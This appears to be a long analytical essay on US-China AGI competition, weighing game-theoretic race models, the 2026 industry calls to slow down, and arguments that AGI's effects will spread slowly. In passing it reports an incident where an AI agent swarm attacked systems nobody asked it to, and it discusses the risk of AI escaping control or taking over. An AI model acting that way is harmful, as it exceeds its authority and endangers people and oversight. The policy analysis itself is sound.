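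Amodei proposed a similar sequence in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, expand its AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. The remaining adversaries would grow more isolated until they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. His call for an industry-wide slowdown came less than two years later.

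In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, formally recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. In its 2025 report, the Commission proposed another national technology goal, for quantum computing by 2030.

A plan to win the race first and bargain with China afterward also has a credibility problem. If superintelligence lets its owner dominate everyone else, nobody can punish the owner for breaking a promise to share the benefits or leave China alone. China would have less reason to trust that promise than one made today, while it can still retaliate. That would give it a strong motive to avoid coming second by speeding up, or by stealing or attacking American technology. People who reject a treaty because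 promises aren't credible can't easily rely on this later promise instead.

The plan also requires a lead that China cannot steal. Christiano argues in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the files that contain a trained model. Otherwise China could take a superintelligence while it was still improving itself, and American companies would no longer dare to slow down even if they saw their AI going wrong. Aschenbrenner agrees about security and warned in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American labs. A country with poor security may therefore gain less from racing than it expects, because some of its progress speeds up its rival.

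### A race that both sides expect to lose

Fear of coming second can lead a country to deploy AGI even when it expects to be worse off as a result. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows this with a model of two countries that are already racing. *V* is the value of a safe AGI and *I* is the cost of deploying it. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the second country gets a share *s* of its value while the first gets the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country *H*. The expected payoffs are

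going first: (1 − *s*)π*V* − (1 − π)*H* − *I*

going second: *s*π*V* − (1 − π)*H*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Provided *s* is below one half, going first is better than going second once *V* passes the preemption threshold,

*V*ₚ = *I* / ((1 − 2*s*)π).

But going first is better than nothing happening at all only once *V* passes a second threshold, which does include the catastrophe:

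*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − π)*H*) / ((1 − *s*)π).

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If *I* is 10, *H* is 100, the AGI has an even chance of being safe, and the second country gets nothing, the thresholds are 20 and 120. If AGI is worth 60, the expected payoff is −30 for going first and −50 for going second, so each country would rather go first even though it expects a loss. Doubling *H* to 200 raises the upper threshold to 220 but leaves the lower one at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring any country in it.

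Rearranging the thresholds shows that the region exists whenever

*H* > *sI* / ((1 − 2*s*)(1 − π)).

If the second country gets nothing, any catastrophe at all is enough. (Tan prints a different condition, which includes *V* and does not follow from the two thresholds.)

Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive if its rival refrains too, so the risk of catastrophe is only a reason not to strike. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a plain-language version of Tan's argument, which concludes that trust cannot stop the race to AGI.

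The model doesn't establish that. Comparing first place with second makes sense if someone is about to deploy, and Tan assumes the rival will accelerate. If both countries can also wait, and each gets zero when both do, the example above gives these payoffs, with A's listed first. When both deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first incurs *I*.

| AGI worth 60 | B waits | B deploys |
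|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −50, −30 |
| **A deploys** | −30, −50 | −40, −40 |

This is a stag hunt, and A should wait if it thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that B will wait too. Trust could therefore stop the race inside the suicide region.

But AGI may become more valuable. At a value of 150, deploying alone has an expected payoff of 15, which beats waiting, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries expect the value to pass 120, each expects the other to deploy then, and would rather deploy slightly earlier at a small expected loss than risk coming second. Restraint then unravels back to the lower threshold, as it does with a known end date. This result is just as sensitive to doubt about when the critical moment will come. It is still the best support Tan's model gives the futility view, because it explains why two countries that would both prefer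 to wait might fail to do so.

A short timeline makes this worse by leaving less time for safety research. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe AGI rises with the time countries spend on that research, quickly at first and then more slowly. This table shows the thresholds for three values of that chance, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Chance that AGI is safe | Going first beats going second above | Going first beats nothing happening above |
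|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 50 | 450 |
| **50%** | 20 | 120 |
| **90%** | 11 | 22 |

At 90%, the suicide region has nearly disappeared. This result does not depend on discounting, and Tan notes that it holds however patient the two countries are.

A country that is confident in its own caution will find racing more attractive. Suppose each country gives its own AGI a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 30%. Going second then means an expected loss of 70, while going first means an expected loss of at most 60, even if AGI is worth nothing. Tan uses the term "saviour premium" for the difference this belief makes. The premium grows with *H*, so a country that fears catastrophe more has more reason to hurry. Tan also doubts that a limited AI disaster would calm the race, because it would raise estimates of *H* without making second place any better.

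Tan's remedies change the payoffs. In the example, guaranteeing the second country about 45% of AGI's value would close the region completely. A country could instead post a bond before deploying AGI and forfeit it if independent inspectors had not certified the AGI as safe. For full effect, the bond would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan concedes no country could afford. Both remedies need an enforcer. A winner that dominated its rival could refuse to share, just as it could break Aschenbrenner's later bargain.

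### Weapons, repetition and first strikes

Root begins with a single-round game that ends in mutual sabotage, then adds three features of the real rivalry: "wonder weapons" (new arms that an AGI breakthrough makes possible), repetition, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the rivalry less stable.

The result for repetition is surprising, since repeated play made cooperation possible in Axelrod's tournaments. But Axelrod's players had the same options in every round, regardless of how the last one had gone. In a technology race, a gain in one round can carry over into the next, so a longer game can make an early lead more valuable. Wonder weapons raise the value of being first, and the possibility of a preemptive strike gives a country that fears one a reason to strike before its rival does.

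Root also considers risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate against proliferation.

Sabotage could also weaken the claim that a country can benefit from cheating before anyone can punish it. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to seize AI supremacy can expect rivals to attack its data centres before it succeeds. A cheating state would then lose its lead before it could use it. This works only if rivals notice in time and everyone believes they would act. In Root's single-round game, the countries carry out the sabotage instead of just threatening it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, seeks stability through mutual restraint,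 reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### How much depends on the date

Aschenbrenner claims that the winner's advantage will last and that a lead of months may decide the race. Both claims could be just as true if AGI were twenty years away, because they depend on a winner-takes-all prize and sudden progress rather than on a short timeline.

The last two steps, that a country can benefit from a breach before anyone can punish it and that promises are therefore worthless, do depend on the timeline. If AGI is twenty years off, a country that secretly breaks a cap on training still has most of the way to go, and its rival has years to find out and respond. If AGI is one year off, the cheating country may need only months to get there. How far the two countries are from AGI when they stop determines how long a cheat must stay hidden.

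How well a deal protects against cheating depends on when it is made. If both sides adopt a cap well short of AGI, a side that cheats still has a long way to go, at least until better algorithms shorten the distance. The same cap adopted a year before AGI gives little protection. Short timelines are therefore a good argument against relying on a late deal, but also an argument for making one early. Aschenbrenner would answer that neither government will want a deal until it is convinced, and by then it will be too late.

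### Defenders in 2026

Tan makes the most developed recent case that voluntary restraint will fail, but treats the race as a disaster to prevent. Open enthusiasm for racing is easier to find in business. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Silicon Valley increasingly describes competition with China as an existential battle, and calls this story a convenient shield against regulation. Companies have an interest in the conclusion, which is a good reason to examine their argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

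Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented from the September slowdown proposal, and Parekh sided with him. This is weak evidence of support for Aschenbrenner's view, because one can oppose a slowdown without thinking that a bargain with China is impossible. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, comes closer to Aschenbrenner's premises. Zweibelson expects AI to exceed human ability within a decade and to disrupt war immediately and totally. That would make being first more valuable, but also make a race more frightening.

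Someone who accepts that a treaty is futile need not favour a race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI systems more resilient, prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever path AGI takes, rather than try to win or to slow progress down. This would be a poor substitute for winning if a lead of months were decisive and permanent, but otherwise Washington could survive second place and would have much less reason to race.

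## The case that short timelines make restraint urgent

An official who expects AGI in three years can also conclude that both countries should slow down now, because a rushed project leaves little time to find out whether its AI will follow instructions. If the danger of losing control is large enough, being the only country to build AGI is worse than holding back, even if the rivalry ends on the day AGI arrives.

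### How much danger is enough

An August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, works out how large the danger has to be. Let *W* be the value of winning with an AGI that stays under control, *D* the harm if control fails, and *q* the chance that it fails. If neither country builds AGI, nothing changes and both get zero. A country that builds it while its rival pauses can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is less than zero when

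*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have each put the chance of doom at 10% or more. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual deterrence cannot work for AGI unless that chance is "well north of 50%". That would be right only for someone who thinks losing control is less bad than winning is good.

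In Axelrod's theory, the threat of later retaliation has to outweigh the temptation to cheat now. Above this threshold, a country that cheats while its rival pauses makes itself worse off, so there is no temptation to outweigh. Discounting doesn't change this, because the prize and the disaster both come when AGI does, and a discount rate shrinks them equally. A nearer date therefore doesn't weaken the case for restraint, and it strengthens that case if less time for safety research raises *q*.

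The threshold does not depend on the harm from coming second, because a country whose rival has paused cannot come second. Fear of losing therefore can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But if the rival builds AGI, a country that paused still faces the danger of an uncontrolled AGI and has given up its own chance to win. It will want to race if it expects its rival to, so it needs to trust its rival in order to pause.

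The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that each side has an even chance of winning if both race. Pausing is then better if the rival's chance of also pausing is at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). This table gives that minimum chance for *D* = 9*W*.

| Chance of losing control | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 100% |
| **15%** | 63% |
| **20%** | 44% |
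| **30%** | 26% |
| **50%** | 11% |

A leader who is just worried enough to prefer a mutual pause would still race unless certain that the other side would pause too. One who sees a 30% danger could pause despite considerable doubt. Fear of losing raises the confidence a leader needs. If coming second is three times as bad as winning is good, a leader who sees a 20% danger needs to be 62% confident that the other side will pause, up from 44%.

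The post also assumes that the first AGI decides the outcome, so a second one adds no danger. If the losing country's AGI could also escape, joining the race would add to the risk, and at high values of *q* a country would do best to pause even if its rival raced.

### Why a decisive lead is dangerous to build

Katzke and Futerman reach the same kind of game without estimating *q*, by working out what a decisive military advantage would involve.

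A lead in AI can be decisive only if AI improves so fast that no rival can keep up. Methods for controlling AI would then have to improve just as fast, and those that work on one generation might fail on a far stronger one. An AI that could overwhelm China's armed forces would also threaten America's if its operators lost control of it.

A decisive lead also gives the other side a reason to attack before it loses its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might judge a limited strike on American data centres or chip factories less risky than waiting. Keeping the research safe from Chinese spies would protect the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to use force.

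China might refrain from attacking if it did not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. China might also refrain if it expected to win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

The last danger is a domestic coup. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China, which would make seizing power much easier. A race increases this risk because the project would have to be fast and secret, with little public oversight.

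Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a country would build superintelligence anyway. In it, the US government thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the US doesn't. If the US government regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, it will go ahead, because the risk of losing control is smaller. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

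That is hard to reconcile with their claim that a "non-negligible" danger is enough to make both countries prefer restraint, and that checks on compliance could be far from perfect. By the reasoning in their example, a country needs to be 90% sure that its rival will hold back if the danger of building is 10%, but only 60% sure if the danger is 40%. Adding the risks of war and tyranny to the risk of losing control might bring the total to 40%. The argument therefore depends on the danger being large, and someone who thinks it is small can accept the rest of the argument and still want to race.

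### Leaders and laggards

The analysis so far has assumed that the two countries are equally likely to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) allows one of them to be ahead. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though anyone can check the mathematics.

Each country chooses once, either to race or to pause for the sake of safety. A country that pauses can still get to superintelligence first, but its chance of doing so falls if its rival races. The choice depends on four variables:

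- The **capability gap** is how far the leader is ahead in computing power, research and the like.
- The **winner's advantage** runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1.
- **Technological uncertainty** reflects doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it takes to build it. The more there is, the less a given lead improves the odds of winning.

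In the model, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a country that raced wins, and none if the winner paused. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. In an older survey, the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5%. The 15% is a judgement from within that range, and it is generous to assume that a pause removes all danger.

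The model has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both countries pause because a catastrophe would be so damaging. "Trust" is a stag hunt, in which each country does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In "Preemption", a race is the only stable outcome. In "Subversion", the leading country pauses while the other races to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues find that preemption is most common when the two countries are nearly level. Racing helps a leader by reducing its chance of losing, so it gains much more from racing when a rival is close behind than when it is almost sure to win. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that evenly matched countries would each have to fear both the other's unsafe AI and domination by the other, a dilemma with "no options".

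A wider gap has the opposite effect on the laggard, which has more to gain by cutting corners because it is likely to lose if both countries pause. The numbers below come from the formulas in the paper's appendix and assume that the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Leader matches a pause if *C* is at least | Laggard matches a pause if *C* is at least | Outcome when *C* = 2 |
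|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 1.6 | 1.6 | Trust |
| **73%** | 0.4 | 2.8 | Preemption |
| **95%** | any value | 3.9 | Subversion |

Restraint can be easier at exact parity than with a modest gap. If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, two evenly matched countries could both hold back. With a modest gap, the country behind would race whatever the leader did, and the leader, knowing this, would race too. An American lead makes Washington more willing to pause but Beijing less willing to join it.

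Confidence about the technology also strengthens the case for racing. Doubling the uncertainty in the top row lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8. People with short timelines usually have few doubts that AGI is possible, which weakens their case for restraint, even if the danger they see strengthens it. Reducing the risk from racing from 15% to 5% raises the top-row threshold to 2.9, although in this model a country that races less recklessly also gains less speed.

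### What leaders would have to believe

These thresholds apply to what the people in charge believe, and they may think the danger is small. On September 13, 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that whoever wins AI wins, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国*, 2026). Someone with that view probably believes that *W* is large, *q* is small, or both.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the risk more seriously. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. Much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It shows that officials were worried enough to sign statements and fund research, but not that they would give up a lead. They also say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

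Persuading only one government of the danger achieves little, because a single sceptical government is enough to prevent restraint. Take *D* = 9*W* again, and suppose Washington puts the danger at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%. Beijing then expects to gain by building AGI while Washington pauses, so it will build regardless of what Washington does. Washington would have preferred a mutual pause, but it knows Beijing will build, so it races too.

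Leaders may also value winning more highly. If a win is as good as losing control is bad, the threshold rises from 10% to 50%. One reader of the August post commented that a win could be worth even more than that to someone who wants to fill the universe with their own values, and that a leader might personally see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author replied that few government officials think about life extension this way, although the heads of AI companies might.

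A pause that makes AGI safer could also give each country a reason to end it. Suppose safety research during the pause cuts the danger from 20% to 5%. Building AGI alone would then have a positive expected payoff, so each country would want to leave the pause first. If both foresee this, each has a reason to leave slightly earlier, as in Tan's model. Roussel and colleagues model a single decision, but they expect that in a longer game countries would pause only until they valued getting ahead of their rival more than further safety. The two countries would therefore need to agree at the start on how the pause ends.

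### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, many people building AI began calling for ways to slow it down. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that a pause could give governments and safety teams time to build safeguards, according to DigiconAsia. They said a pause would require major labs in several countries to act together under common rules. They also warned that even well-meant restraint between the United States and China could break down if one side feared falling behind, which is how cooperation fails in a stag hunt.

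On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the full text and counts 1,224 signatures, a little under half of them from Anthropic. The letter warns that AI research may soon be automated and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It says countries as well as companies face competitive pressure, but it never mentions China.

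Some signers were more explicit about the international race. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI noted that many experts think an intelligence explosion is plausible within two years, and called it urgent to start building the capacity for international coordination that each side could verify. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, feared an international race to the bottom that no nation would win. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who expects a deal to fail because timelines are short, both see short timelines as a reason to start work on one.

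Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no lab could risk slowing down alone. That is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, but in a stag hunt each lab would slow down if all the others did. The letter suggests that many employees think the labs are in a stag hunt, though only about 4% of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operations had signed it by the first evening.

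Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons to slow down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

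The essay proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that they comply.

Amodei was much more guarded about China. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that Americans and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead. If the United States sharply limited its own AI because it believed China would slow down, and China did not, China could gain a geopolitical advantage. According to 观察者网's summary of the essay, any agreement therefore needs strict verification, and for now the slowdown should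 not go so far that the United States and its allies lose their lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them.

This restraint is more limited than a mutual pause. A slowdown that stays within the American lead needs no Chinese cooperation, so it can start at once, but it can last only as long as the lead does. Chip controls can lengthen the lead, but in Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider gap makes the laggard less willing to pause. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) likewise expects China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that Washington be ready to threaten throttling and use that threat to obtain a mutual deal.

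Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds a contradiction in Amodei's position. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, it is unclear why the United States should expect to keep control of it. Katzke and Futerman make the same objection to racing. Amodei can reply that building AI carefully reduces the risk, and that a lead gives developers time to do so. His position is consistent if the lead is long enough for the safety work to succeed.

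Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, joined the heads of the other AI companies in backing the September call, according to Parekh. 观察者网 reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk agreed that AI development needs an appropriate slowdown or oversight. This support does not commit any of them to Amodei's conditions on China.

### A delay of six weeks

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation, including a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He again asked the US government to seek to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

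Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, which is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The delay applies to one company, and that company's smaller-scale research continues. It does show that a leading developer will accept some disadvantage to slow down while its rivals carry on, but it is too small to show what that developer would do if its lead were at risk.

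On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits over time. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). An agreement among American labs would not restrain Chinese labs unless they joined it or Beijing imposed the same limits.

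Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules that protect them from competitors. In September, Sacks had said that OpenAI and Anthropic were free to slow down on their own if they really thought their models were dangerous.

Companies that fear losing control of AI may still refuse to slow down alone, because in a stag hunt nobody wants to be the only one who holds back. Their refusal is poor evidence that they are insincere. Sacks has a stronger case about their interests, because large companies can usually afford audits and waiting periods more easily than small ones, and a slowdown that preserves the American lead also preserves the lead of the companies proposing it.

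### Plan A

Lifland criticises Amodei for asking too little. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If he is right, a slowdown no longer than the American lead would end before the safety work was finished, and a deal with China would probably be necessary.

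The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. Washington would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The group's own proposal for that slowdown is called Plan A. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, Washington would switch to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing to China and trying to slow China down as well.

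The order of these steps suits a stag hunt, where the difficulty is convincing the other side that you will hold back. A country that planned to race could still promise restraint, but it would be reluctant to stop research, because that gives up part of its lead. Stopping should therefore reassure Beijing more than a promise would, and more than a six-week delay at one company.

The pause would still be a gamble, because Beijing might see it as a sign of sincerity or as a chance to catch up. Plan B limits the loss only if Washington can tell which view Beijing has taken before the US lead is gone.

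Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, has published his guesses about which path the world will take. He revised them after the July letter, and according to Mowshowitz he became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. The letter was good evidence about what AI researchers want, but a deal would depend on the US and Chinese governments.

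## The case that the rivalry has no near end date

Some people doubt that the arrival of AGI will be decisive, though the cases for racing and for slowing down both assume it. One reason is that AGI, or at least its full effect, may be further off than the short forecasts suggest. Another is that even an early AGI may leave the two countries facing each other much as before. If either is true, each country still has reason today to value the other's good behaviour ten years from now.

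### Invention and adoption

The best-known version of the first doubt comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and adoption, when people and organisations take up the products and change how they work. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they conclude that no level of capability will have sudden effects, and that a company's announcement of AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on.

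Adoption takes time partly because AI has to handle unusual cases. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that it will often have to learn these on the job in real organisations. Ajeya Cotra replies there that better models might carry over what they learn from fields where data is easy to collect. People can also leave unused a capability they already have. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying ones used its reasoning models on a given day, according to figures from Sam Altman that O'Reilly cites.

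Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies the same idea to great powers. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, as summarised in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he argues that leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on spreading a technology widely through the economy. UBS's interview with Ding highlights the example of Britain, which led in steam power but later lost ground to the United States and Germany. In a South China Morning Post interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he said that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades will decide the contest between the United States and China.

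Ding's cases are good evidence that inventing a technology first is not enough to win. They are weaker evidence about how long AI will take to spread, because AI might help people redesign factories, which steam engines could not do.

In his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s. He assumes that major economies and armed forces will then need more than a few years to integrate it. His definition of AGI is demanding, since it requires an AI that can improve itself.

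### Which parts of this view 2026 has weakened

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. More proofs soon followed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). These results and METR's time horizons make a late date for AGI harder to defend. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), published that same month, they wrote that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society.

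The gains do challenge the claim that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies even if it starts to improve itself. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan once held that such recursive self-improvement would be no exception. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he said more cautiously that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His new position is easier to defend, but it depends much more on how well AI can do AI research.

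Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an AI agent, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the $3,000 unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking it. A repeat of one experiment with a different model produced nearly all the same failures.

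Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. The main agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed. Both this result and METR's later finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic can be true, because an AI that can't run a research project alone can still save a great deal of time for people who can.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Microsoft also claims that AI has spread faster than any earlier general-purpose technology, which would count against the view that adoption will take decades. But the number of users doesn't show how much organisations have changed the way they work, and Narayanan and Ding expect that change to be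 slow.

Armed forces may be even slower to absorb AI. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), reports the view of Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. He compared a force that can't do so to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

AI progress in 2026 has weakened the case that AGI is far away much more than it has weakened the case that AGI's effects will take years to spread. An official can expect AGI in 2028 and still plan for a rivalry in 2040. But slow adoption across the economy would do little to reassure Beijing if a single secret American programme could disarm China.

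### Why the loser would still have nuclear weapons

James Fearon argues in his chapter of the RAND collection that no such programme is likely to succeed. Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To change this, AGI would have to let its owner destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in one strike, or stop almost everything the opponent fired back.

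A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. If it had 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would succeed only 37% of the time. An attacker could build in some redundancy, but Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds of an attack nobody had ever tried.

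The defender can also make the attacker's job harder. Decoys are cheap, and Edward Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, argues that combining the data from all the sensors may be too hard for any computer. A cyberattack on the defender's command systems would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Countries can guard against such attacks by disconnecting those systems from outside networks.

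A perfect defence looks even harder. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and an attacker can fire many of them alongside decoys. Even if a shield stopped every missile, a country could still smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or release underwater drones near the rival's ports. Russia has been developing a nuclear-armed torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

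Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, including those of the officers in charge of nuclear weapons. But if that were possible, he isn't sure that these weapons would be among the five biggest problems.

Fearon likens a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. China could therefore lose the race to AGI and still resist demands that threatened its vital interests.

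China's nuclear weapons would not protect it from every loss. Fearon accepts that AGI could help its owner seize less important territory, and that a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly strengthen the owner's conventional forces for a time. No one would believe a Chinese nuclear threat over a broken promise to share AI's benefits. China's survival would keep the rivalry going, but China would also need smaller punishments to enforce a deal on AI, such as resuming its own AI development or cutting off trade.

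### How big a lead would have to be

Even leaving nuclear weapons aside, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring domination. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A decisive advantage may require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas advocates of racing tend to assume that at some level a one-level lead is enough.

A gap that large would be hard to open. Each advance at the frontier may be more expensive than the last, while a follower can train its model on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. On a common five-level security scale, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would keep out a determined major state. An intelligence explosion could open the gap faster than a follower could close it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would also make the leader more likely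 to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would dominate.

Military power also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which a better model does not produce by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) for the view that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. *Engines of Power* draws on the history of electricity and other general-purpose technologies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly concludes that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence (CNAS 2026).

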